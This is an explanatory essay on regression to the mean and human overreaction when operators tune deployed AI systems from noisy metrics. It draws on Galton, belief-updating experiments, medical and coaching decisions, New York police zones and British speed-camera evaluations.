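# Regression to the mean and human overreaction in tuning deployed AI systems

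## Why an extreme reading is usually followed by a more ordinary one

When two measurements of the same thing agree only imperfectly, an unusually high or low first reading is followed, on average, by one closer to the mean. This effect is called regression to the mean, and it occurs even if nothing has changed between the measurements. Someone who acts on a bad reading and then measures again therefore tends to see an improvement whether or not the action helped. The regression fallacy is crediting an action for a return to normal that would have happened without it.

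People who run deployed AI systems, such as customer-service chatbots or recommendation engines, track outcome metrics. These are numbers computed from what a system did in a given period, such as the share of audited conversations that contain a failure. When a metric gets worse, the operators change something.

### How operators tune a live system

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and practitioner sources and divides monitoring into six stages: defining acceptable behaviour, observing the system, detecting departures, notifying the people responsible, analysing the cause and responding. Software does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still do much of the configuring and investigating. The response may be a new configuration, a retrained model, a rollback to an earlier version or a guardrail, which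 is a filter that blocks or rewrites unacceptable output.

Teams can also adjust a system built on a large language model by changing its prompt, the written instructions that the model receives. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a procedure in which a team sets limits on unacceptable breakage, computes metrics for each category of risk and, when drift exceeds a limit, adapts the prompt, revises the workflow or switches to a fallback. Changing a prompt can take very little effort. *AURA* (2026) describes a set of AI agents that diagnose faults in recommender systems. Their prompts are kept in a database, so engineers can edit or roll back a prompt without redeploying any software. This is convenient, but it also makes it easy to change a prompt in response to a worrying number.

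There is little evidence that monitoring of this kind works. Naveed and colleagues found that, of the 78 sources that presented an approach or a tool, 45 had no formal evaluation and only nine evaluated monitoring in live production. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) adds that few organisations can reliably assess output quality in production beyond basic error rates and response times. Without a better test, the natural way to check a change is to look at the next reading of the metric that prompted it.

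### True rate and noise

Each reading combines the system's true rate with noise. The true rate, which nobody observes directly, is the long-run rate the system would show if it ran unchanged and someone could measure it without limit. Noise is the difference between the reading and the true rate that comes from chance or measurement error.

Some of the noise comes from sampling. An audit covers a few hundred conversations out of perhaps many thousands, and a different few hundred would have given a different count. The rest comes from grading, whether the grader is a person or an AI judge (a model that grades another AI system's output against stated criteria). *MOSS* (2026), which describes a framework for monitoring search and recommendation systems, tested an AI judge before and after changes to its response format and scoring instructions, using the same 419 pairs of items and recommendations.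 For the most common type of recommendation, the changes raised the share of alerts that were correct from 67.4% to 75.7% and cut the share of sound recommendations wrongly flagged from 16.3% to 9.8%. Unlike chance errors, a shift like that does not fade by the next week, so a team that edits its judge has to re-establish what a normal reading looks like.

Quality control has a parallel distinction, which the physicist and engineer Walter Shewhart worked out at Bell Laboratories in the 1920s. Common-cause variation comes from a system that has not changed, while special-cause variation comes from a specific change or fault. Mohammed (2024), in *Statistical Process Control*, illustrates the difference with handwriting. He wrote the letter "a" seven times with the same hand and pen, and no two came out identical. It would be a mistake to sort the seven into better and worse and try to learn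 from the best, because the same process produced them all. An eighth "a" looked plainly different because he had written it with his left hand.

The two kinds of variation call for different work. A special cause needs detective work to find it. Common-cause variation shrinks only when someone changes the underlying process, and asking why this week was worse than last week leads nowhere. It does not follow that the failures in an ordinary bad week are unreal or harmless. Each one happened to a user, and a team may have good reason to want a lower true rate. What the team will not find is a reason why that particular week was bad. (Shewhart's tool for telling the two apart, the control chart, plots a metric over time with limits on how far it should vary if nothing has changed.)

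### Galton's seeds and families

The idea of regression comes from the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, who first noticed it in plants. Friends around Britain grew seeds of different sizes for him, and large seeds produced offspring smaller than themselves, while very small seeds produced larger ones. He then collected family records, and in *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886) he compared the heights of 930 adult children with those of their 205 pairs of parents. He multiplied the women's heights by 1.08 and averaged each couple's heights into a single "mid-parent" height. On average, the children's heights were only two-thirds as far from the population average as their parents' heights were, so parents three inches above average had children about two inches above it.

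Galton explained the effect by heredity. He thought a child inherits partly from remoter ancestors, who are ordinary on average, and that their influence dilutes the parents' as water dilutes wine. But he also read his table in the other direction and found that the parents of an unusually tall man deviated from the average only one-third as much as he did. Dilution by ancestors cannot explain that, since children do not pass height back to their parents. Bland (2017), in *Errors of Measurement*, describes the effect as statistical, not genetic.

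Galton's board, on which small balls fall through rows of pins and spread out, shows the reason. Balls that finish far to the left were, on average, nearer the centre halfway down. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) explains that this happens because there were more balls in the middle that could drift left than balls at the extreme left that could drift right. Similarly, an extreme reading is more often an ordinary case that chance pushed outward than a still more extreme case that chance pushed inward.

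### The formula

For two readings with the same mean and the same spread, and a straight-line relation between them, the expected size of the effect is:

expected second reading = mean + correlation × (first reading − mean)

Ostermann, Willich and Lüdtke (2008), in *Regression toward the mean*, write this as E(Y₂ | Y₁ = y₁) = μ + ρ(y₁ − μ). Y₁ and Y₂ are the two readings, and y₁ is the value of the first. E is the expected value, the average over many repetitions, and μ is the mean that both readings share. The correlation, ρ, measures how closely the two readings move together, and in the cases that matter here it lies between 0 and 1. The first reading's distance from the mean is y₁ − μ, and ρ is the fraction of that distance one should expect in the second reading.

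At a correlation of 1, the expected second reading equals the first, so there is no regression. At a correlation of 0, the last term is zero and the best forecast is the mean, however extreme the first reading was. Most measurements fall in between. Bland had 185 students' pulses taken twice in one class, each time by a different fellow student. The overall averages were 72.6 and 73.3 beats a minute. Students whose first reading was around 60 averaged 66.2 on the second, although their hearts had not sped up. By the formula, that implies a correlation of a little under 0.6. Similarly, students whose second reading was around 60 had averaged 65 on the first.

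Regression to the mean occurs whenever the correlation between successive readings is below 1. Healy and Goldstein (1978), in *Regression to the mean*, point out that measurement error is only one cause. Real short-term fluctuations and lasting differences in how fast individuals change also lower the correlation, so Healy and Goldstein resist calling the effect a mere artefact.

The formula's conditions can fail. Healy and Goldstein note that no general statement holds if the relation is a curve. If the two readings differ in spread, usually measured by the standard deviation, the correlation has to be multiplied by the ratio of the second standard deviation to the first. *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding*, a reply to Shiffrin and his co-authors, gives an example using heights, with standard deviations of 2 inches for parents and 2.8 for children and a correlation of 0.5.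 Parents 2 inches (one standard deviation) above average then have children 1.4 inches (half a standard deviation) above average. If the spread grows enough, the expected second reading can be further from the mean in inches, though never in standard deviations. Ostermann and colleagues report that one critic called the whole effect a myth on these grounds. The criticism goes too far when a process's spread is steady, but it is a fair warning when the spread is growing.

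The forecast also depends on which mean is used. Healy and Goldstein imagine a father 180 cm tall in a population averaging 160 cm. With a correlation of 0.5, his son's expected height is 170 cm. If the father turns out to belong to a group averaging 166 cm, the forecast becomes 173 cm. A chatbot team faces the same problem when its traffic changes. If a new group of customers with harder questions has joined permanently, last year's average is no longer the right mean for forecasting the metric.

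### An audit of 500 conversations

Suppose a team audits 500 randomly chosen conversations each week, and the true failure rate is a steady 2%. The team should expect 10 failures on average. The standard deviation of the count is √(500 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 3.1, so counts from 7 to 13 are routine. This assumes that failures occur independently. If they cluster, say because one frustrated user retries the same request, the counts will vary more.

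One week the audit finds 17 failures, an observed rate of 3.4%. The chance of finding 17 or more in any given week is about 2.6%, so a team that audits every week will see such a count a little more than once a year on average, even when nothing is wrong.

The expected count for the following week is still 10. The true rate has not changed and the new sample is independent of the last one, so the correlation between the two weeks is 0 and the formula gives the mean. The count is therefore expected to fall by 41%, from 17 to 10, with no action taken, and there is about a 97% chance that it will be below 17. Almost any intervention the team makes that week, even a useless one, will seem to have helped.

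If the true rate had been drifting slowly, part of the bad week's excess would carry over to the next. With a correlation of 0.5 between one week's count and the next, the forecast after 17 would be 13.5, a fall of 21%. A count of 17 could also come from a real fault. If a fault had raised the true rate to 3%, the team would expect 15 failures a week and would see 17 or more about one week in three. Later counts would then average about 15, and a team that dismissed the 17 as noise would leave the fault in place.

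### What does not follow

Regression to the mean can occur while the spread of readings stays the same, so it is not a force that pulls every reading toward the average. Such a force would shrink the spread. Senn (2011), in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean*, simulated the blood pressure of 1,000 untreated people on two occasions, with nearly the same average and spread each time. The 285 who qualified as hypertensive on the first occasion averaged more than 2 mmHg lower on the second. Other people had moved up from the normal range, but a doctor who followed only the 285 would not have seen this.

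An unlucky week does not make a lucky one more likely. After a week of 17 failures, the audit team should expect the usual 10 the next week, not 3 to offset the extra seven. If the next nine weeks bring 90 failures in total, the ten-week average is 10.7. The average gets closer to 10 as the record grows because the seven extra failures are spread over more weeks.

It is also wrong to conclude that an intervention failed just because regression could explain the improvement. Ostermann and colleagues describe a version of the formula that adds a term for the treatment effect, so that a real effect and regression can both contribute to the same change. In one of their examples, eight students who had failed a test took a refresher course, and their average score rose from 57.4 to 60.4. An ordinary before-and-after test puts the probability of a gain that large by chance at about 4%. Allowing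 for regression toward an assumed overall average of 75 raises the probability to 16%. The course may have worked, but eight scores are too few to tell. In *Regression to the mean continues to confuse people and lead to errors*, Andrew Gelman quotes a letter by Halliday and colleagues about an exercise programme whose least active participants had made the largest gains. They wrote that the programme might be effective, but that the study had not convincingly shown it.

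The audit team is in a similar position. A prompt edit that cut the true rate from 2% to 1.5% would be worthwhile, but it would lower the expected weekly count from 10 to 7.5, which is less than one standard deviation of the weekly noise, so one good week after the edit is weak evidence about whether it worked.

### From reading to credit

The arithmetic holds for any noisy metric, but most of the evidence on how people respond to such metrics comes from medicine, management and policing, with little so far from teams running AI systems. These teams could fall into a loop. The audit returns a reading of 17, someone judges that the system has got worse, and the team intervenes, perhaps by adding a paragraph to the prompt. When the next reading is 11, the team credits the new paragraph, much as flight instructors once credited their scolding when cadets flew better after a bad landing. The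 paragraph stays in the prompt, and the team is ready to try the same remedy in the next bad week.

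## How people decide that a noisy signal means something has changed

Whether a count of 17 failures means that something has changed depends partly on how noisy the audit is and how often the system changes. Suppose the only fault the audit team fears is one that raises the true failure rate from 2% to 3%. A count of 17 is then about seven times as likely with the fault as without it. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, multiplies the team's earlier odds of a fault by seven. If the system was sound last week, the probability that it is now faulty is about 12% if such faults appear in 2% of weeks, and about 63% if they appear in 20% of weeks.

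The size of the audit matters just as much, but a dashboard that shows only the failure percentage leaves it out. If the team had checked 2,000 conversations and found the same 3.4% failing, the probability of a fault would be about 98%, even with faults appearing in only 2% of weeks.

Few people work out how likely it is that a noisy signal reflects a real change before they react to it. Psychologists and economists have measured how far people's intuitive estimates are from the correct ones, mostly in students and online volunteers, and have found both overreaction and underreaction.

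### Two urns and a hidden switch

*Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) reduces the problem to drawing coloured balls. A computer draws from an urn that holds mostly red balls. Before any draw, it may switch permanently to an urn that holds mostly blue balls. The participant sees ten draws and, after each one, states the probability that the switch has happened.

The experimenters varied the precision of the signal by changing the mix of balls in the urns. In the noisiest version, one urn was 60% red and the other 60% blue, so a blue ball was only 1.5 times as likely to be drawn from the mostly blue urn as from the mostly red one. In the other two versions, it was 3 times and 9 times as likely. The experimenters also set the chance of a switch before each draw at 2%, 5%, 10% or 20%, which made 12 combinations. The screen displayed both settings throughout, so participants had enough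 information to work out the right answer, and they earned more for being accurate.

The right answer after each draw takes two steps:

before the draw: p′ = p + (1 − p) × q

after a blue ball: odds of a switch = d × p′ / (1 − p′)

Here p is the probability, after the previous draw, that the switch has already happened, and q is the chance of a switch before the next draw. The first step raises p to p′ to allow for a switch between draws. The second step multiplies the odds by d, the precision of the signal (1.5, 3 or 9), or divides them by d if the ball is red.

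Suppose the first two balls are blue. With noisy signals (d = 1.5) and a 5% chance of a switch, the probability that the urn has changed is about 17%. With precise signals (d = 9) and a 20% chance, it is about 97%. Someone who answers 60% in both cases has overreacted in the first and underreacted in the second.

Massey and Wu expected this sort of mistake. They called it system neglect, meaning that people react mainly to the latest signal and give too little weight to how noisy the signal is and how rarely the system changes. They took the idea from the psychologists Griffin and Tversky, who had found that people attend to how striking evidence is and neglect how reliable it is. Suppose a coin lands on one side 70% of the time and you have to work out which side. Getting 32 heads in 60 flips is stronger evidence for heads than getting four in five, though it feels less convincing. Only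 the surplus of heads over tails matters, and it is four in the first case and three in the second.

### What the participants did

In the first experiment, 40 people at the University of Chicago each judged 18 series of draws. Their probability estimates moved in the right direction but usually not far enough. After a blue ball, the median estimate rose by 8.4 percentage points, compared with 15.8 under Bayes' rule. Participants underreacted in 11 of the 12 combinations.

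In percentage points, the shortfall was largest when signals were most precise and switches most likely, with a median rise of 11.6 points against a correct rise of 23.1. When signals were noisiest and switches rarest, the median rise was 2.2 points against a correct 5.6, which is a larger shortfall as a share of the correct rise. These medians alone are therefore weak support for system neglect.

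The better evidence comes from a model that Massey and Wu fitted to all the answers. It keeps the structure of Bayes' rule but replaces the chance of a switch, q, with α × q, and the precision of the signal, d, with d to the power β. For a perfect reasoner, α and β are both 1 in every condition, and for someone who is only cautious, they may be lower but stay the same across conditions. System neglect predicts that α will fall as switches become more likely and that β will fall as signals become more precise, and this happened in all nine possible comparisons. Participants treated a 2% chance of a switch as if it were about 3.4%, and a 20% chance as if it were 10%, so a tenfold difference shrank to a threefold one. A sixfold difference in precision shrank to a little under threefold.

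Random error could produce a similar pattern. When the correct answer is close to 100%, there is little room to err upward, so random errors look like underreaction. To rule this out, the second experiment used series of draws chosen so that the correct final answer was between about 40% and 60%, whatever the settings. For example, three reds followed by three blues, with noisy signals and rare switches, gave almost the same correct probability (41%) as a different series with precise signals and frequent switches. The pattern remained, and 29 of the 32 participants leaned the predicted way in most comparisons.

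In a third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball, a task closer to making a decision. They changed their predictions after 16.1% of draws, while an ideal predictor would have changed after 11.3%. An ideal predictor switches to blue as soon as the blue urn becomes the more likely source. With the noisiest signals and rarest switches, participants first predicted blue when the true probability of the blue urn was only 11% on average. With the most precise signals and most frequent switches, they did not predict blue until it had reached 90%.

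On the whole, people underreacted when they stated probabilities and overreacted when they made choices. Massey and Wu suggest that someone stating a probability starts from the previous answer and adjusts it a little, whereas a choice between red and blue leaves no room for a small adjustment. An operations team often faces the second kind of decision. It may think there is a 12% chance that the chatbot is broken, but it has to either edit the prompt or leave it alone.

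### Whether experience corrects the error

In those experiments the settings changed from one series to the next, so participants had little chance to get used to any one system. *Learning to Detect Change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2013) gave 240 people 20 series each and kept the settings fixed for each person. After every series the computer revealed whether and when the switch had happened.

Practice helped a little. Participants earned 84.2% of what a perfect reasoner would have earned in the first four series and 86.6% in the last four. System neglect was strongest at the start, but in the last four series 39 of 48 comparisons between conditions still fit the pattern expected from system neglect. Participants did most of their learning when signals were precise. When signals were noisy and the chance of a switch was 5%, their answers moved slightly further from the correct ones, though this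 could easily be chance.

Li and colleagues traced the difference to the quality of the feedback. With noisy signals, a blue ball is often followed by a red one, and the participant can't tell whether the first reaction was wrong or just unlucky. How often this happened accounted for 40% of the variation in learning between conditions, but there were only 12 conditions. Teams that watch noisy metrics probably learn even less from experience, because nobody tells them afterwards whether something had really changed.

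*Detecting Regime Shifts* (Wang, Wu and Wu, 2025) replicated the task in a brain scanner, with 30 people in the main experiment, and found a more pronounced version of the pattern. Participants treated a 1% chance of a switch as if it were 3.7%, and a 10% chance as if it were 6.5%. Those who paid too little attention to the rarity of switches were no more likely than others to pay too little attention to noise. Sensitivity to the precision of signals correlated with activity in a network of frontal and parietal regions, while sensitivity to the chance of a switch correlated with activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead.

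The scans do not establish what causes the behaviour. In their published assessment of the paper, *eLife*'s editors noted that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. For example, participants might drift toward the average of all the settings they had met during the session. The distinction matters less to someone running a monitoring system, because either mechanism makes people too eager to see change in a stable system with noisy measurements and too slow to see it in a volatile, well-measured one.

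### Weak signals and strong ones

System neglect concerns a system that may change while someone watches. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) reports a related error in a simpler problem, where the state is fixed and people only have to judge how strong the evidence is.

The direction of news is usually obvious, but its strength is not. A rise in failures is bad news, for example, but it can be hard to tell how bad. Someone who is unsure will sensibly shade their estimate of the strength toward a middling value, which makes weak evidence seem stronger than it is and strong evidence seem weaker.

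In the first experiment, 500 online participants saw one card drawn from one of two decks and judged which deck it had come from. One deck held more diamonds and the other more spades, in proportions ranging from almost even to about 95 to 5. Participants treated the weakest signals as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. They switched from overreacting to underreacting at a signal that should move a person from 50% to about 64%. Earlier experiments had mostly used stronger signals than that, which helps explain why so many reported underreaction. In a second experiment, which varied the starting odds and used another 500 people, the switch came at 68%.

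Cards are an artificial test, so the researchers also asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning after a made or missed shot, and compared the answers with a calculator based on past games. A basket changes a team's chance of winning only a little in the first quarter but may change it a lot near the end. Fans' estimates moved about 1.6 times as much as they should have after first-quarter shots, and less than two-thirds as much as they should have after fourth-quarter shots.

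Nobody knows the correct probability at each moment in real betting and financial markets, so Augenblick and colleagues needed a different test. They added up the squared changes in a market's implied probability and compared the total with the fall in uncertainty over the same period. The two should match on average, because when a rational person's beliefs move, the person must, on average, be becoming more certain. If a team's chance of winning goes from 50% to 53% and straight back, beliefs have moved but uncertainty hasn't fallen, so a market that does this regularly is overreacting.

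They applied the test to more than five million bets on about 260,000 sporting events. In all five sports, prices moved too much early in the game, when news was weak, and too little at some later stage, when it was strong. In basketball the change came around the end of the third quarter, close to where it had come for the fans. Options on the S&P 500 share index from 1996 to 2018 showed the same pattern. The beliefs they implied about where the index would stand on a given date moved too much months ahead of that date and too little in roughly the last ten trading days.

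The market evidence is less direct than the experimental evidence because prices combine many people's beliefs with their appetite for risk, and because other errors, such as neglecting the starting odds, can also make beliefs move too much. It is still useful because it shows the same reversal where people had real money at stake.

In the audit, counts of 13 and 17 might both cause alarm, but these results suggest that people would tend to misjudge them in opposite directions. Suppose the team is checking for a fault that would raise the true rate to 3%, and starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the fault is present. A count of 13 is only about 1.3 times as likely with the fault as without it, so it should raise that estimate to about 57%, which is well inside the range where people read too much into evidence. A count of 17 should raise it to about 87%, where people read too little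 into evidence. If a team still overreacts to a 17, the more likely reason is that it has forgotten how rarely the system breaks.

### Judging the state and forecasting the next number

People's answers also depend on the form of the question. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2024) told participants about imaginary firms that were either good or bad. A good firm's share price grew by 100 a month on average and a bad firm's by 0, with random variation around both. After seeing one month's growth, participants either stated the probability that the firm was good or forecast the next month's growth.

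The two answers should be the same number. If the firm has a 70% chance of being good, its expected growth is 70% of 100 plus 30% of 0, which is 70. But when participants judged the chance that the firm was good, they underreacted to the news in 61% of their answers and overreacted in 24%. When they forecast the firm's growth for the next month, they underreacted in 40% of their answers and overreacted in 54%.

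Fan and colleagues found that people took different shortcuts in the two tasks. When they judged the firm, the most common shortcut was to leave the starting probability unchanged, in 30% of answers. In forecasting, that share fell to 22%, and two other shortcuts appeared. In 20% of forecasts, people answered exactly 100 or 0, as though one month had settled what kind of firm it was. In another 12%, they repeated the number they had just seen. The gap between the tasks barely changed when the researchers showed participants their own probability judgments while they made the forecasts, so difficulty with the arithmetic does not explain it.

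People seem to rely on whichever available number looks most like the one they have to produce. When the researchers made the judgment task resemble the forecasting shortcuts more closely, people used the shortcuts more often in that task too. Fan and colleagues kept this explanation in the version of the paper they published in *Econometrica* in 2026.

Both tasks have a counterpart in monitoring. An engineer who asks whether Tuesday's release broke the chatbot is judging a hidden state. But reading a dashboard is more like the forecasting task, because the viewer sees a failure rate and is prompted to predict next week's rate in the same units. Predicting the same number again amounts to setting the correlation in the regression formula to 1. A manager who sees 3.4% and expects 3.4% again will be surprised by a drop to 2% and will look for a cause of the improvement. The comparison with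 dashboards is an inference from the design of the experiment, whose participants forecast share prices.

### Reactions to a single bad outcome

Laboratory participants know the odds and have little to gain or lose from their answers. Doctors and coaches also change course after single outcomes, despite their experience and the much higher stakes.

In *Impact of Adverse Events on Prescribing Warfarin in Patients with Atrial Fibrillation*, Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues (2006) studied 530 doctors in Ontario who had a patient admitted with a major bleed while taking warfarin. Warfarin lowers the risk of stroke from atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, but it can cause serious bleeding. The study compared how these doctors treated other patients with atrial fibrillation in the 90 days before and the 90 days after the admission. The odds that a patient received warfarin were 21% lower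 afterwards, with a 95% confidence interval from a 38% reduction to no change.

The doctors learned little from the bleed, since bleeding is a known risk of the drug. The study also found no significant change in prescribing after a patient who had not been taking warfarin had a stroke. If doctors were simply learning from experience, we would expect them to prescribe more after such strokes. Perhaps they give more weight to harm that follows from something they did than from something they didn't do.

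Singh (2021), in *Heuristics in the Delivery Room*, found a similar reaction in the records of about 86,000 births. After a delivery had gone badly, the doctor was more likely to switch methods for the next patient, from vaginal delivery to caesarean section or the reverse. A doctor can learn very little from one woman's complications about which method suits the next, so new information is a poor explanation for the switch.

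A basketball team that loses by one point has played almost as well as one that wins by one point, so the two results provide nearly the same evidence about whether the coach's plan is sound. Yet Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015) found in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* that professional coaches were more likely to change their starting line-up after a narrow loss than after a narrow win, even when their team had been expected to lose.

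Coaches may change the line-up after a defeat without believing that anything about the team has changed, because owners and fans want to see a response. An engineering manager could want the same after a bad week, and a change made for show still alters the system.

### Comparing this month with last month

Many organisations present their numbers as comparisons between two figures, which makes these errors hard to avoid. Police managers, for example, commonly compare this month's crime figure with last month's, or with the same month a year earlier, and ask for an explanation if it has gone up. In *Binary Comparisons and Police Performance Measurement* (2015), Simon Guilfoyle, a British police officer and researcher, argues that two figures cannot show whether a difference is unusual, because they don't indicate how much the figure normally varies.

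With the audit team's numbers and a true rate that stays at 2%, this week's count will be higher than last week's about 45% of the time, and higher by five or more (a rise from 8 failures to 13, for example) about 15% of the time. A report that marks every rise in red would therefore be red nearly every other week even though nothing had changed, and several times a year the rise would look dramatic.

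Participants in the urn experiments gave too little weight to the noise level and the chance of a switch, even though both were shown on the screen. A manager who sees only two numbers and an arrow doesn't have either piece of information. Even someone who fully understood Bayes' rule would need the longer record to apply it to a two-point comparison.

### Whether people always overreact

In the experiments, which could detect both errors, people overreacted to some signals and underreacted to others. The field studies found overreaction, but they were designed to detect responses to events that should have had little effect on people's judgments, so they could not show whether people also ignore signals that should have a large effect.

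Massey and Wu mention business examples of both overreaction and underreaction. In the late 1980s Xerox saw Japanese chipmakers move to an X-ray-based manufacturing method, took it for a lasting shift in the technology, and committed significant resources to a change that never came. A decade earlier the bicycle maker Schwinn had dismissed the mountain bike as a fad. It lost its lead in the American market and eventually went bankrupt. Massey and Wu acknowledge that cases picked in hindsight prove little, but a general warning against overreaction would encourage mistakes like Schwinn's.

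The number of possible explanations also affects how strongly people react to a signal. In *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024) repeated the standard task with two possible states and found the usual underreaction. When they added a third state, most participants overreacted, and the overreaction grew as the number of states rose to 11. Ba and colleagues suggest that people faced with many possibilities focus on the one that best fits the signal and neglect the milder ones in between. Participants also overreacted to surprising news and underreacted to news that confirmed what they expected.

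A live AI system can be anywhere from sound to badly broken, and a bad reading makes people think of the worst case, which can lead them to overreact. But a team that has seen a dozen false alarms expects the next one to be false too, and may mistake a real failure for noise.

People also differ in the errors they make. Gonzalez-Fernandez (2024), in *Belief Bias Identification*, tested the same participants for a wide range of errors and found that most cancelled out across the group, with neglect of the starting odds the exception. However, a monitoring decision often falls to whoever is on call, so other people's errors can't offset that person's.

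System neglect predicts when people are more likely to overreact or underreact, but not which error is more common overall. It predicts overreaction to small audits of a system that seldom changes, and underreaction when the metric rests on tens of thousands of conversations and the system changes every few days, with new prompts, new model versions and new kinds of user. Many teams face both situations, perhaps with a small weekly audit of rare harmful answers and a precise hourly count of failed requests. Advising such a team to react less would help it avoid overreacting to the audit, but would make it more likely to miss real changes in the request count.

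## How picking the worst cases creates an apparent recovery: police zones, speed cameras and high-cost patients

Most organisations watch many numbers at once and send help wherever the latest figures are worst. Police forces pick their most violent blocks, highway authorities their most dangerous stretches of road, and AI teams the product areas with the most failures. This is a sensible use of scarce resources, but it makes the chosen areas very likely to look better afterwards. Ranking by a noisy count selects areas that were unlucky along with areas that have a real problem, and the bad luck does not carry over.

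### Why the worst units improve on their own

People make this error when they rank units by a recent count, intervene in the highest-ranked ones, and then compare those units' next counts with the counts used to select them.

The effect is easiest to see when all the units are identical. Suppose a city has 1,000 blocks and each averages 0.2 shootings a summer. By chance alone, about 18 blocks will have two or more shootings in a given summer, for a total of about 36. If the police send extra officers to those blocks the next summer and this has no effect, the expected total there is still only three or four shootings, a fall of about 90%.

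The fall is smaller when each count contains more events, so small units and short periods enlarge the apparent recovery. If the city groups its blocks into areas of ten, each area averages two shootings a summer, and the expected fall in the worst 2% or so is 69%. If it also ranks the areas on ten summers instead of one, the expected fall shrinks to about 36%. Volatile counts also enlarge the apparent recovery. For example, a single feud can cause several shootings on one block in a month, followed by none for years.

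Real blocks differ from one another, so part of a bad block's excess persists. For readings that follow a bell curve, Linden (2013), in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, gives a formula for the expected change in a group that someone has selected for its high readings:

expected fall = C × standard deviation × (1 − correlation)

C is the number of standard deviations by which the selected group's average exceeds the overall average. It is about 1.4 for the highest fifth and grows as the selection gets stricter. Linden checked the formula on simulated medical costs for untreated patients, with an average of $5,000 and a standard deviation of $1,350. The average cost of the most expensive fifth of patients fell by $472 the next year when the correlation between the two years was 0.75, and by $1,417 when it was 0.25.

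The formula can understate the effect when the data are skewed. Linden also looked at 118 people in the untreated group of a health-coaching study. Those with the worst physical health scores improved by 8.3 points in three months, while the formula predicted 3.4. Shootings are even more skewed, since most blocks have none. Applying the selection rule to a city's own records is therefore a safer way to estimate the effect there than using the formula.

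### New York's police zones

In May 2026 Vital City, a journal about urban policy, did this for New York. Since 2023 the city's police department has sent extra officers on foot into small zones where crime has recently spiked, and by the summer of 2026 it had 72 zones and up to 3,800 officers a night. The department credits the zones with large falls in crime. It told the City Council that major crime inside them fell by more than 28% over the first ten weeks of 2025, and shootings by 50%, according to testimony in citymeetings.nyc's *CompStat evolution and zone based policing approach* (2025). For January to April 2026 it reported 62.5% fewer shooting incidents in the zones than a year earlier.

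Vital City asked what would have happened in such places without the officers. For every summer from 2010 to 2025, it ranked the city's blocks by recent crime count and selected the worst ones until they covered 12 square miles, the area of the police's 2025 summer plan. It then compared each summer's count in those blocks with the previous summer's. It did this for shootings and for street violence, such as robbery and assault, and tried ranking the blocks by counts from the previous three years, the previous year and the previous summer.

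According to Vital City, no zone strategy was running from 2015 to 2023. Shootings in the simulated zones still fell by an average of 76% when blocks were ranked by the previous year's count, while shootings citywide rose by an average of 6% a year. Ranking by the previous summer alone produced an average fall of 88%, because the same few months were used both to select the blocks and as the baseline. Street violence, which is more common than shootings and so less erratic, fell by 32% with the one-year ranking and 55% with the one-summer ranking, while it rose by 2% citywide.

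The period partly overlaps with two zone programmes. Operation Impact ended during 2015, and the current zones began in May 2023. But neither was running in the summer of 2020, the city's worst in two decades, when shootings in New York rose by 150% from the year before. Shootings still fell by 47% in the blocks with the worst record for the previous year, and by 80% in those with the worst previous summer. The increase happened in blocks that were not on the list. Police running a programme in the listed blocks could have claimed to have halved shootings there.

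The department's own figures are no larger than these. It reported 47% fewer shootings in its zones in the summer of 2025. In its School Safety Zones, which it chooses based on the previous year's record, it reported 53% less crime and over 75% fewer shootings in the early months.

The simulation shows that a large fall should be expected whether or not the deployment worked, so the fall alone cannot show whether it did. This does not mean that the officers achieved nothing, and Vital City does not say so. Nor does the gap between the simulated 76% fall and the reported 47% fall mean that the police made things worse, because the two figures are not directly comparable. The department has not published its method for choosing zones, and real zones are clusters of neighbouring blocks, whose combined counts probably swing less than those of the single worst blocks in the simulation.

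### What extra policing does achieve

A better estimate compares the zones with similar places that did not get the officers. MacDonald, Fagan and Geller (2016) did this for Operation Impact, which began sending new police graduates into high-crime areas in 2003. In *The Effects of Local Police Surges on Crime and Arrests in New York City*, they divided the city into 8,091 small areas and compared the zones with other areas in the same precinct in the same month, from 2004 to 2012. They estimated that the zones reduced reported crime by 12%, or by 14% when they allowed for effects on neighbouring areas. According to Vital City, the department usually claimed reductions of between 20% and 44%, based on comparing each zone with its own previous year.

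Police might have picked areas just after a spike, so MacDonald and his co-authors estimated separate effects for the two months before and after each zone began. The estimated reduction shrank to 10%, which suggests that recent spikes had influenced the choice. In another check, they compared each area with its own long-run level and allowed for local trends. The effect on total crime was then much smaller and no longer statistically significant, although robbery, assault and burglary still fell. They prefer their original models because the check treats areas in the same precinct as independent, although those areas became zones together. Their best estimate, a reduction of 10–14%, depends on that judgement.

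Randomised trials avoid this problem. If researchers first list the worst places and then randomly choose which ones get extra patrols, the effect of luck fades equally in both groups, and any remaining difference is due to the patrols. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies of police work at small high-crime places, 27 of them randomised. On average, hot spots policing reduced crime by a small but statistically significant amount. The effect was smaller in the randomised studies but still significant, and crime in the surrounding streets was more likely to fall than to rise.

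So the police are right to concentrate on the worst places, but wrong to measure the benefit by how far crime there falls from its peak. In New York, measuring it this way may have made the benefit look several times larger than it was.

### British speed cameras

By 2004 Britain had speed cameras at more than 4,000 sites, most of which needed a minimum number of recent collisions to qualify. The years used to qualify a site often overlapped with the years later used as its baseline. Road researchers recognised early that this could exaggerate the cameras' effect, and their evaluations show how much correcting for it can change the estimate.

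Mountain, Hirst and Maher (2004), in *Costing lives or saving lives*, studied 62 fixed cameras on roads with a 30 mph limit. Fatal and serious accidents within 500 metres of the cameras fell by 34%. The researchers attributed 18 percentage points of that fall to regression to the mean, 5 to the national trend and 11 to the cameras, though the 11 was within the range of chance. Injury accidents of all kinds fell by 26% on the same stretches of road, and regression explained only 5 points of that. The cameras cut these accidents by 25%, but an upward national trend partly offset the reduction. There were about six times as many injury accidents as fatal and serious ones, so chance had less influence on the count.

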